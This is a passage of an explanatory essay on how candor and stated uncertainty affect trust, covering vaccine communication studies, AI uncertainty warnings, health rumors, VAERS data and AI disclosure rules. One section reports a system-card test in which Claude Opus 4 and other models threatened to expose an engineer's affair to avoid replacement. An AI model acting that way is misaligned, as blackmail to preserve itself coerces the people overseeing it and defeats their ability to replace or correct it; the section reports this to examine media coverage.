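Chatbot users can't go to the home of whoever is responsible for an answer, or see whether the chatbot's maker is getting rich from it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that formal institutions, such as libel law, or online platforms could in theory create similar accountability. A local clinic that vouches for the mole chatbot would be closer to the canvassers' position, because patients know where it is and can go elsewhere. But they can punish the clinic only for mistakes they find out about, and a missed melanoma may go unnoticed for months. Looking at a canvasser's slippers also tested only honesty, so a volunteer who sincerely passed on wrong instructions would have passed.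 An honest clinic that had bought a bad chatbot would pass the same test.

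## What admitting weaknesses and uncertainty does to trust and to uptake

The Liberian canvassers who gave out their phone numbers made it easy for people to hold them responsible if their advice proved false. Advisers can also show honesty by admitting facts that weaken their case, such as a vaccine's side effects. Someone who only wanted people to obey would leave those facts out. But the same facts are reasons to reject the advice, so candor may lead people to trust an adviser more and follow the advice less. That loss of influence is harmful only if the advice was right for the people who turned it down.

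### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

When COVID-19 vaccines became available, some researchers called for "radical transparency", meaning that officials should publish bad news about the vaccines even if it put people off. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Participants read either vague reassurance about a vaccine or specific facts, favorable in some messages and unfavorable in others.

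Unfavorable facts about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it made people less trusting and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Specific facts that were neutral or favorable increased support for the vaccine, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. In the lottery experiments, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the adviser less but followed the advice more. Trust can therefore rise while uptake falls, or the reverse.

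It is less clear that candor raised trust above what it would have been with no message. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, discuss an early version of the study and point out that it used a fictional vaccine and had no control group that read no message. Without that group, higher trust after a candid message could mean that candor raised trust, that vagueness lowered it, or both. An official who has to announce something would have the same reason to be candid in each case.

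Petersen told Aarhus University that the hesitancy caused by candor is "reason-based", so officials can still respond to it. Someone who worries about blood clots may change her mind on learning how rare they are, but someone who suspects a cover-up has little reason to believe the next announcement. This is plausible, but the experiments recorded what people thought after reading a message, so they don't show how many of the newly hesitant a later explanation would persuade.

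Officials may also lose less uptake when they disclose a drawback if they put its size in context. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* describes a randomized trial with 8,998 people in the United States and Britain. Adding the label "very low risk" beside the rate of a side effect raised willingness to take the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points, and adding a comparison with deaths on the roads raised it by 2.4 points. The comparison gives readers a way to judge the rate, while the label mostly supplies a conclusion and would probably have some effect even if the risk weren't low.

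### Detailed facts that changed few minds

Kerr and colleagues found that detailed information about real vaccines had little effect on whether people wanted one. In January 2021, they had 2,097 British adults read one of four texts or nothing. One text was a table of benefits and harms from a trial of Moderna's vaccine. It listed pain at the injection site for 90.1% of vaccinated adults under 65, compared with 18.8% of those who got a placebo. Another covered the same trial in questions and answers, with only rough figures for side effects. The other two explained how regulators had approved the vaccines so quickly and how the vaccines work.

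| Text | Would accept a vaccine |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| Table of benefits and harms | 84.4% |
| Questions and answers | 84.7% |
| How regulators approved the vaccines | 87.6% |
| How the vaccines work | 82.9% |

The differences were not statistically significant. With about 420 people in each group, these percentages alone could not rule out a seven-point drop caused by reading the table. But participants also answered seven questions about how willing they were, which gave a finer measure. On that measure, the data were about 1,000 times more likely under the researchers' model of no effect than under their model of an effect.

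Participants may not have fully absorbed or believed what they read. The two texts about the trial put the vaccine's efficacy at about 94% to 95% for most adults, but every group's average estimate was between 75% and 78%. People who had read the table guessed that 27% of vaccinated people get mild or moderate side effects. That was higher than the 18% guessed by people who had read nothing, but far below the share who got sore arms. They did feel better informed, which matters if the purpose is informed consent.

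In a second experiment, 2,217 British adults read either nothing or messages modeled on those of public health bodies. Some messages called the vaccines safe and effective, while others stressed uncertainty about their efficacy and asked people to keep their distance after vaccination. The cautious messages did not significantly reduce willingness to get a vaccine. They also did not make people more inclined to keep up precautions, which was their purpose.

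These results conflict with Petersen's less than they seem to. Petersen's participants learned about the drawbacks of a vaccine they knew nothing else about, while Kerr's learned that a real vaccine worked very well and often caused a sore arm. Most of Kerr's participants had also made up their minds, since 87% of those who read nothing already said yes. Candor probably reduces uptake more when the admitted drawback is serious and new to the audience. That explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments were not designed to test it. A direct test would present mild and serious drawbacks to the same population.

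Kerr's first experiment also provides little evidence about trust in officials, because the texts named no source. The later *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. It tested different messages about the vaccines on 2,928 British adults. One message, adapted from the National Health Service's website, encouraged vaccination, while another set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those who had started out neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. If candor mainly reassures doubters, a sample full of people who already favor vaccination will show little benefit from it.

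### When the facts change

Most of these experiments measured reactions to a single message, but officials usually have to speak again, sometimes to say that they were wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, had 328 British adults imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. For half of them, the representative confirmed that it was 60% effective and would reduce infections. For the other half, the representative said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a better estimate, and that they hoped infections would fall. Everyone then read that, a week later, the best research put effectiveness nearer to 40%.

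At first, the two announcements produced equal trust and equal willingness to take the vaccine. After the bad news, trust and willingness both fell further among people who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for each). With an effect of that size, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the confident version would have lost more trust about 60% of the time.

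The cautious representative was wrong too, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%. People may have credited the admission that the data were poor rather than the accuracy of the range. The two speeches also differed in several ways, so we can't tell which part helped.

Two larger experiments had similar results. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024) gave some of their 2,165 participants a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Giving a range also partly protected people's confidence in the vaccine when the results turned out worse than expected but still within the range. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024) had 800 people read a fictitious announcement that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. They found that admitting uncertainty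 protected the authority against a loss of trust when the evidence changed.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials sometimes made confident claims that events contradicted. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 763 people in Germany who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About a third (34.7%) said that official communication had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, 11.8% said it had made them more open, and the rest reported no change. Of those who had become more skeptical, 91% had found the communication incomprehensible. Their main complaints were that claims by politicians and scientists hadn't matched reality, and that they had heard the vaccines were 90% effective and then seen many vaccinated people catch the virus. Among participants who thought information had been missing,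 the most common request was for detailed figures on side effects.

The survey can't show that poor communication caused the skepticism. People don't always know what changed their minds, and someone who had turned against vaccines for other reasons might well blame officials afterwards. The survey also sampled hesitant people, so it probably missed those whom official messages had won over early and can't measure the overall effect of those messages.

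Full information also did not clearly earn these people's trust. Wegwarth and colleagues showed them four messages and asked which was most trustworthy. About 28% chose the one that gave both benefits and harms as numbers out of the same total, and 29% chose the one that gave only a figure of 90% effectiveness. The fewest, 19%, chose the one that made the benefit look large by giving it as a percentage and the harms look small by giving them as absolute numbers. People seem to have recognized the most misleading message, but not noticed that the ordinary claim of 90% effectiveness left out the harms.

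### When candor costs trust as well

Some experiments have found that admitting uncertainty lowers both trust and uptake. Ratcliff (2024), in *Framing COVID-19 Vaccine Preprint Research as Uncertain*, reports that people who read a hedged news article about vaccine research found the scientists and the reporting less trustworthy than those who read an unhedged version. The hedged article's readers also had less favorable attitudes to vaccination and weaker intentions to get a vaccine. The strength of their reaction depended on their beliefs about knowledge and on how much they wanted to hear about scientific uncertainty.

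The kind of uncertainty seems to matter. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), by two Canadian government researchers, distinguishes gaps in knowledge, disagreement among experts, and imprecise numbers. It reports that disagreement often damages trust, while imprecise numbers usually do little harm, especially when the communicator gives a narrow range rather than just saying the figure is uncertain. Wording also matters. In one experiment, "sort of" made some people think less of a communicator, while "may" did not. In another, a scientist lost trust after calling a result on long COVID "of limited significance", which implied that the result was hardly worth reporting.

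These distinctions explain some of the conflict, since a range of 50% to 70% still gives people something to act on, but they don't explain all of it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States, in which people read about evidence that wearing glasses might protect against COVID-19. Including a margin of error made them less likely to say they would wear glasses. In Norway, a margin of error combined with plain language also made the information seem less trustworthy. In the United States, any such fall was small and not statistically significant.

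The researchers consider the drop in intentions logical, because people have less reason to do something that may not work. On this view, good communication should lower uptake in such cases. By the same reasoning, exaggerated doubt should do harm, and a change to an American government website provided a test of this.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its statement that vaccines do not cause autism, which a large body of research supports. The new text claims that studies have not ruled out a link and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting one. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get them, and trusted the CDC less. Their political party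 made little difference, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

This is evidence against expressing false doubt, not against admitting real uncertainty. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt out of proportion to the evidence. Readers' loss of trust in the CDC doesn't seem to have been a warranted response to its page becoming less accurate, because readers who had noticed the inaccuracy would not have become more afraid of vaccines. They may have trusted the CDC less because it accused health authorities, on the page, of ignoring evidence.

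It is risky to justify candor by promising higher uptake later. Defenders of candor often argue that people who trust the authorities will accept the next vaccine, but this assumes that trust causes uptake, and the surveys from Monrovia and North Kivu showed only that the two are correlated. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment with adults under 60 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. They read real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic, chosen so that most had later proved right or most had proved wrong. In a pretest, this changed people's trust in science considerably (*d* = 0.74), but the researchers found no effect on people's intentions to protect themselves. The experiment concerned general trust in science rather than trust in a health authority, and a single reading session may not have the same effect as years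 of experience.

### Why lost uptake means something different for AI

A vaccine recommendation is good advice for nearly everyone who receives it, with exceptions such as people with certain allergies. If a health authority loses ten percentage points of uptake, most of the people it loses would have been better off with the vaccine. Vaccination can also protect others, so some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

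A chatbot gives each user different advice, and some of it is wrong. If people follow less of it, the effect depends on which advice they stop following. The table compares the vaccine and the chatbot using invented numbers. The vaccine is right for 99 people in 100, and the chatbot is right about 80 of the 100 moles it judges. In both cases, people follow 70% of the advice without a warning and 60% with one.

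| | Advice followed | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no warning | 70% | 69.6 |
| Vaccine, with warning | 60% | 59.8 |
| Chatbot, no warning | 70% | 62 |
| Chatbot, same warning on every answer | 60% | 56 |
| Chatbot, warning on 20 doubtful answers | 60% | 66 |

In the last row, 14 of the 20 doubtful answers are wrong. People follow only 20% of the doubtful answers but still follow 70% of the rest. Uptake falls by ten points in all three comparisons, but the number of correct decisions falls by about ten with the vaccine, falls by six with a chatbot that puts a warning on everything, and rises by four with a chatbot that warns only when it is likely to be wrong.

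The vaccine experiments are therefore a good guide to labels saying that AI was used and to general warnings, such as a line under every answer saying that the system can make mistakes, but a poor guide to warnings that vary with the answer. If a hospital's doctors followed its AI system less after the system began to express doubt, that alone would not show whether anything had gone wrong.

Warnings on particular answers can also backfire. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so a warning that makes people less likely to follow flagged answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. A chatbot would have to be good at detecting its own mistakes to be that selective.

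The woman with the mole can see a doctor if the chatbot says it's harmless but expresses doubt; she doesn't have to assume it's melanoma. Suppose the answers the chatbot flags as uncertain are wrong 30% of the time and its other answers 5%. A hundred appointments would catch 30 mistakes among people with flagged answers, but five among people with other answers. The warning is useful even though most flagged answers are right, because it helps people see which answers are most worth checking.

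### AI systems that express doubt

In the best-known experiment on this, from 2024, Sunnie Kim and her co-authors asked 404 people medical questions, and most of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less, and their own accuracy rose. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from less agreement with wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

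So people relied on the system less overall, and the reduction that mattered was on its wrong answers. This is the pattern in the last row of the table, but it depends on wrong answers carrying expressions of doubt more often than right ones. If every answer carried the same phrase, people couldn't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Mark Steyvers and his co-authors (2025) had participants read language models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers any better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence in each answer, participants' estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The experiment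 did not measure how far people would have acted on those estimates.

Only the second of these improvements helps people choose between answers. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A chatbot that is right about 80% of moles could say "80% sure" every time and be perfectly calibrated. The woman would usefully learn how much to trust the chatbot in general, but not whether the answer she got was one of the wrong ones. To help her judge that, the chatbot's stated confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

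Showing uncertainty doesn't always make people more cautious. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty: on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations stated in an answer, or on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens increased overall agreement with the AI without making people better at detecting its errors. Perhaps the unmarked words looked as if they had been verified.

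Marking relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty markings. They seem to have used the markings in place of an outside check, which would be sensible if the markings were accurate enough but dangerous if they missed confident mistakes. Both this display and the single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Whether that was an improvement depends on how often those answers were right.

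In two experiments described earlier, disclosing uncertainty also gave people limited protection against the AI's errors. Explanations of the AI's uncertainty did not measurably help Warren's fact-checkers tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Showing Khanna's medical students percentages for GPT-4o's top two drugs prevented little of the damage from its wrong advice.

To offer useful warnings, a developer first has to find out when the model is likely to be wrong. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that some methods use the model's internal scores for possible next words, but companies that sell access to their models usually withhold those scores. Other methods ask the model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary, which takes more computation. The paper therefore favors having models express doubt in ordinary words, such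 as "probably" or "I am not entirely sure". This takes little computation and is easy to read, but it works only if the words match how likely the model is to be right.

Commercial pressure works against admitting uncertainty. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and people prefer answers that sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) discusses this as one likely reason that models express too little doubt. A company whose chatbot sounds surer than it should may gain users, whereas health officials in Petersen's experiments gained nothing by being vague.

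Yet a company could also express too much doubt. In the vaccine experiments, people were more forgiving of a mistake if the adviser had admitted uncertainty beforehand, even when the truth fell outside the stated range. If a chatbot hedged every answer, users might forgive every mistake and keep trusting it when its record gave them reason to stop. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and users might instead learn to ignore the hedges. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust in health authorities, and a regular chatbot user may read several such admissions a day.

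## When published information feeds rumor

A company that publishes its AI system's failures can't control how people retell them, just as an agency can't control how people retell the vaccine side effects it publishes. Publishing the facts may displace rumors, because people who know what happened have less need to guess, but it may also give rumors new material. Researchers have two main accounts of why rumors spread, and these differ on what effect more disclosure would have.

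### Filling a gap or judging the powerful

On the first account, rumor substitutes for news. In the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a "basic law" of rumor, which Spiro and Starbird (2023) still use in *Rumors Have Rules* to judge which rumors pose a threat. Under this law, the amount of rumor depends on how much the subject matters to people multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is, so rumor should vanish if either falls to zero. The law implies that a health agency can reduce rumor about a deadly disease by publishing clear facts, even though it can't make the disease unimportant.

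The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia article *Rumor* describes how people who are short of news pool what they know to reach a reasonable estimate. Among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, many reports became more accurate as they spread, because the soldiers checked what they heard and stopped listening to unreliable people. Shibutani adds that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship in Allport and Postman's formula.

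On the second account, rumor expresses a judgment about who has power and what they want. Kaler (2009), in *Health interventions and the persistence of rumour*, examined stories from across Africa that vaccines and other health programs secretly sterilize people. Kaler argues that these stories express widely shared ideas about fertility, collective survival and the unequal power of rich and poor countries, whereas health officials had mostly treated them as failures of communication to be fixed with accurate information. If Kaler is right, a leaflet saying that a vaccine contains no contraceptive would not address the main complaint.

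The two accounts overlap, since Shibutani also thought that people who distrust official sources turn to one another for news, and that denials usually fail. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, goes further and argues that people often create the ambiguity themselves. Around 1969, people in Orléans, France, spread a rumor that dress shops, most of them owned by Jews, were drugging young women and selling them abroad. Officials and civic groups campaigned publicly against it, but townspeople still told researchers that "where there's smoke, there's fire."

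In *A critical examination of research narratives 'rumours' and passive community resistance*, Nyirenda, Sariola and Desmond (2022) found evidence for both accounts in 43 interviews and 17 group discussions about medical research in Malawi. Schools had given children medicine for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, after sending home a letter that didn't mention the side effects of taking it on an empty stomach. Some children fainted. The authorities blamed hunger, but one father said his child had eaten and still came home vomiting. Some parents began to suspect that the medicine was meant to harm their children, and some avoided a later study that only took nasal swabs.

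A fuller letter might have prevented that rumor, as the first account predicts. Other stories contained criticisms that more information wouldn't have answered. People asked why researchers were taking blood from hungry children during a famine, and one parent said there was nowhere to complain. Some villagers feared that mosquito traps would suck their blood at night. Staff explained what the traps were for, but villagers said they stopped being afraid when nobody who had a trap reported any harm.

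In Liberia, a true announcement seems to have fed the rumor that Ebola was a lie told to get money. When the health ministry requested $1.5 million in emergency funds to fight the disease, many people assumed that officials were planning to steal more foreign aid, according to a report that Tsai and colleagues quote. In their Monrovia survey, 38% of respondents recalled having believed the rumor in July 2014. They were looking back about five months, after thousands of deaths, so some may have misremembered or been embarrassed to admit they had believed it.

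### What ended the polio boycott

In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a doctor who led Nigeria's Supreme Council for Sharia, called for a halt to polio vaccination. He claimed to have evidence that the vaccine contained anti-fertility substances. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) reports that five northern states stopped vaccinating, four of them for a few months and Kano for about a year. Nigeria's polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006, though the boycott had ended by then and can't explain the whole increase.

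People in Kano had reasons to be suspicious. In 1996 the American company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children there during a meningitis epidemic, allegedly without informed consent. Jegede (2007), in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*, reports that the trial included 200 children, and that five given the new drug and six given the standard one died. These numbers don't suggest that the new drug was more dangerous, but the complaint was also about consent. A court case brought the trial back into the news three months before the boycott.

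The federal government first tried to settle the question with laboratory tests. Ahmed's council rejected the results because it thought the testing committee didn't properly represent Muslims. It then rejected a second committee that included members of another Muslim group. In February 2004 the government sent state and religious representatives to watch tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia. Kano resumed vaccination that summer, after its representatives approved a supplier in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. The Sultan of Sokoto, the most senior Muslim leader in the north, declared the vaccine safe and led vaccination drives. Kano's governor eventually vaccinated his own daughter in public.

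This mostly supports the second account, because Kano's leaders accepted evidence of safety only after people they trusted had watched the tests. But they had asked for tests, so the facts mattered to them. Too much changed at once to say which step ended the boycott. Politics also played a part, since Kano's governor belonged to the opposition, and one World Health Organization official thought the boycott was a way to get more money from the federal government.

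A test in India made the dispute worse. Haruna Kaita, the pharmacy professor who led it, announced that he had found traces of estrogen, a sex hormone, and called the vaccine "unwholesome, substandard and fake." The polio eradication program blamed impure water used in the test and said the amount would be harmless even if it were real. Kaita called that argument absurd. A parent can't interpret a "trace" without knowing how much would be dangerous, and the reassurance came from organizations she already suspected.

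Catholic bishops in Kenya made a similar claim about estrogen in 2015, but their call for a boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops* attributes the difference to the two countries' histories. Northern Nigerians made little use of modern health services, some connected vaccination with an earlier policy of limiting women to four children, and many remembered the Pfizer trial. This explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in too many ways to confirm it.

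### When the suspicion was partly true

People in Pakistan who distrusted vaccinators turned out to be partly right. In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from children in a compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the operation that July. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims, and it could now point to a real vaccination drive run for the CIA.

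*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the effect of the news on vaccination. It compared children born before the news with those born after it, using survey records of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. It then checked whether the change in vaccination rates was larger in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008, because parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. This comparison excludes the effect of anything that changed rates equally in every district, such as a national vaccine shortage. If rates had fallen by 5% where Islamist parties were weak and by 35% where they were strong, the estimated effect would be about 30%.

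The published paper estimated that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. Because this estimate compares districts, it doesn't measure the fall for Pakistan as a whole and would miss any decline the news caused in all districts alike. It also can't separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda that followed. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In a 2021 version of the paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann put it at 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of Islamist support, while their brief for the Cato Institute gives 9% to 13%.

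Several checks suggest that parents were refusing vaccines, not that vaccinators had stopped coming. Vaccination drives were about as frequent in strongly Islamist districts as elsewhere. Parents there also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors. The fall was larger for girls, the main targets in the sterilization rumor.

The news cleared up an important question by showing that one vaccination drive had been a cover for spying. It also made the false story about sterilization more believable, though on the first account it should have left less room for rumor. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because parents had no way to tell an honest drive from a cover, but unvaccinated children were still at risk of polio. More facts about the vaccine wouldn't have eased the fear of spies. The White House later announced that the CIA would stop using vaccination programs as cover,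 which at least addressed what the agency had done.

### Counting events without a base rate

Some governments publish raw reports of possible vaccine side effects. In the United States, anyone can submit reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) or read them online. CDC's *Advisory Guide to the Interpretation of VAERS Data* warns that a report is not evidence that the vaccine caused the event. Children under one receive more than ten million vaccinations a year, mostly between the ages of two and six months, when some serious medical problems are most common anyway. Some of these problems will follow a vaccination by chance.

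To judge whether a vaccine is causing an illness, a reader needs the base rate, which is how often the illness would occur without the vaccine. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, calculated one for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. If 10 million people received a vaccine that had no effect on the disorder, about 7.7 of them would still develop it within six weeks. Eight cases would be unremarkable, but 80 would be alarming. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the public database doesn't include base rates, and according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the number of people vaccinated is usually missing too. Not everyone reports, so eight reports could mean eight cases or 80.

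The timing of reports can mislead as well. In 2021 the vaccine critic Neil Miller published a paper on sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of a baby. He found that 75% of the cases in VAERS had occurred within seven days of vaccination, and took this as a sign that vaccines were to blame. But a harmless vaccine could produce the same figure. Suppose 600 babies die in the 60 days after a vaccination, ten each day, and people report most deaths that come soon afterwards but few that come later.

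| | Deaths | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 7 | 70 | 42 |
| Days 8 to 60 | 530 | 14 |
| Share in the first week | 12% | 75% |

A vaccine that killed babies could also produce a figure of 75%, so the figure alone can't show whether the vaccine kills them. Researchers would have to count all the deaths, reported or not, and compare the first week with later weeks or vaccinated babies with unvaccinated ones.

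Published research can present reported deaths as if they gave a true death rate. *Mortality Rate and Characteristics of Deaths Following COVID-19 Vaccination* found 55 reported deaths among 6.69 million people vaccinated by early January 2021, and called 8.2 per million the "mortality rate of COVID-19 vaccination." Of those deaths, 37 were among 693,246 residents of long-term care homes. If one resident in five dies each year, about 2,700 people in a group that size would die in an average week, with or without a vaccine. The 37 reports therefore can't be a full count of the residents who died after vaccination, and they are weak evidence of how many died because of it.

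The journal removed Miller's paper in April 2026. Its notice, quoted by US senator Ron Johnson (2026) in a letter to the publisher, cited "serious methodological flaws" in the use of VAERS data. In June the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., demanded "a full explanation," according to Retraction Watch's *RFK Jr. has various stances on retractions. Critics say he's 'politicizing' them* (2026). The journal had already published an explanation, according to Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Retracted SIDS study ignites anti-vaccine debate online*, but many opponents of vaccines alleged a cover-up and treated the correction as evidence for the rumor.

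Publishing more data can also create new ways to misread it. Since May 2025, the public files have included follow-up reports on the same patient, according to HHS's *Guide to Interpreting VAERS Data*. The record is more complete, but anyone who treats each entry as a separate patient will count some patients more than once.

In 2016 Laura Scherer and colleagues tested how people react to VAERS, as described in The Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used*. They gave 1,259 American adults the standard leaflet on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. One group also read an explanation of VAERS with summary figures, which listed 24 reported disabilities and seven reported deaths out of about 10 million vaccinations. Another group read all this and the individual reports.

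| | Would vaccinate a 12-year-old |
|---|---|
| Leaflet only | 73% |
| Leaflet and summary | 78% |
| Leaflet, summary and individual reports | 61% |

Judging by these percentages alone, the five-point gain from the summary could be chance, but the 17-point drop from adding the reports is too large for that. The reports also lowered trust in the CDC. Yet only 2.2% of people who read them thought the vaccine had caused all seven deaths, and the most common answer was that it had caused none. The reports may have had this effect by making harm vivid, or their medical jargon may have left people less sure of their decision.

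Fear of a vaccine can also grow without an increase in reports of side effects. Sonawane, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that the share of American parents refusing the HPV vaccine over safety rose by 79.9% between 2015 and 2018, while the rate of reported side effects fell (*Trends in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Safety Concerns and Adverse Event Reporting*).

### How AI test results travel

AI developers now publish their own systems' failures. With each new model, many release a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails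 described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

The system card also explained that Anthropic had designed the scenario so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement." When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

TechCrunch headlined the story "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline," and the BBC used "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed." A reader could easily conclude that real engineers had tried to shut the model down, or that any threat of removal would lead to blackmail. Both articles explained the setup further down, so people who saw only the headline were the most likely to be misled.

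This differs from the mistake people make with vaccine reports, where the vaccine may have had nothing to do with a death that followed it. The model certainly wrote the threats, but the headlines leave out how often a situation like the test arises. If one working session in a million resembled it, an 84% rate would mean less than one blackmail attempt per million sessions. The result still matters to a company that plans to give a model access to its email, because it shows what the model can do under pressure.

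The headlines could also mislead people about which models are worse. A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also chose blackmail in most runs. A user who left Claude because of the headlines might have switched to a model that behaved much the same way but had received less attention.

The full wording might not reassure everyone. Readers who already think AI companies are reckless may take the system card as an admission of it, while those who think the companies exaggerate may take it as advertising for the model's power. The second account of rumor would predict both reactions.

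No study appears to have measured whether this coverage changed how much users trusted Claude or how often they followed its advice. Scherer's results suggest that a vivid story could lower trust even among people who know that researchers staged it. But lower trust might not change behavior much, since many of the students who argued with GPT-4.5 kept following an adviser they rated unreliable.

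The blackmail test also has little bearing on whether a model can recognize a melanoma. If the headline made the woman doubt the model's opinion of her mole, she would be trusting it less for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. She might still sensibly hesitate to let it manage her email. Researchers could test this by showing people the headline, the full passage from the system card, or neither, and seeing whether they rely on the model for each task.

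## What laws and company disclosures require, and whether they fit the evidence

Anthropic published its blackmail test by choice, but lawmakers now require companies to disclose or explain many things about their AI systems. These rules can help a user judge one answer, let an expert audit a system, or give someone grounds to contest a decision. Information that suits one purpose may be useless for the others. For example, a hospital choosing software needs to know how often the software misses melanomas, and would learn almost nothing from a paragraph about one woman's mole. The table shows the main European and American rules as they stood in early December 2026.

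| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems tell the organizations that use them about accuracy, limits and how to interpret results | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them, and stay aware of overreliance | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
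| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-made content | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations explain certain decisions to the people affected | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance | Software that advises clinicians avoids review as a medical device only if they can check the basis of its advice | Current since January 2026, not binding |
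| US health-record rule | Makers of certified software give users 31 facts about each predictive tool | Ends December 28, 2026 |

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as judging credit or screening job applicants, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. Systems with listed uses now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those in regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

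Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay does not apply to most of Article 50. The exception gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking AI-made content in a machine-readable form (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

### Helping a user judge one answer

The FDA's test comes from a 2016 law. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. An explanation can therefore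 save a company the cost of a device review.

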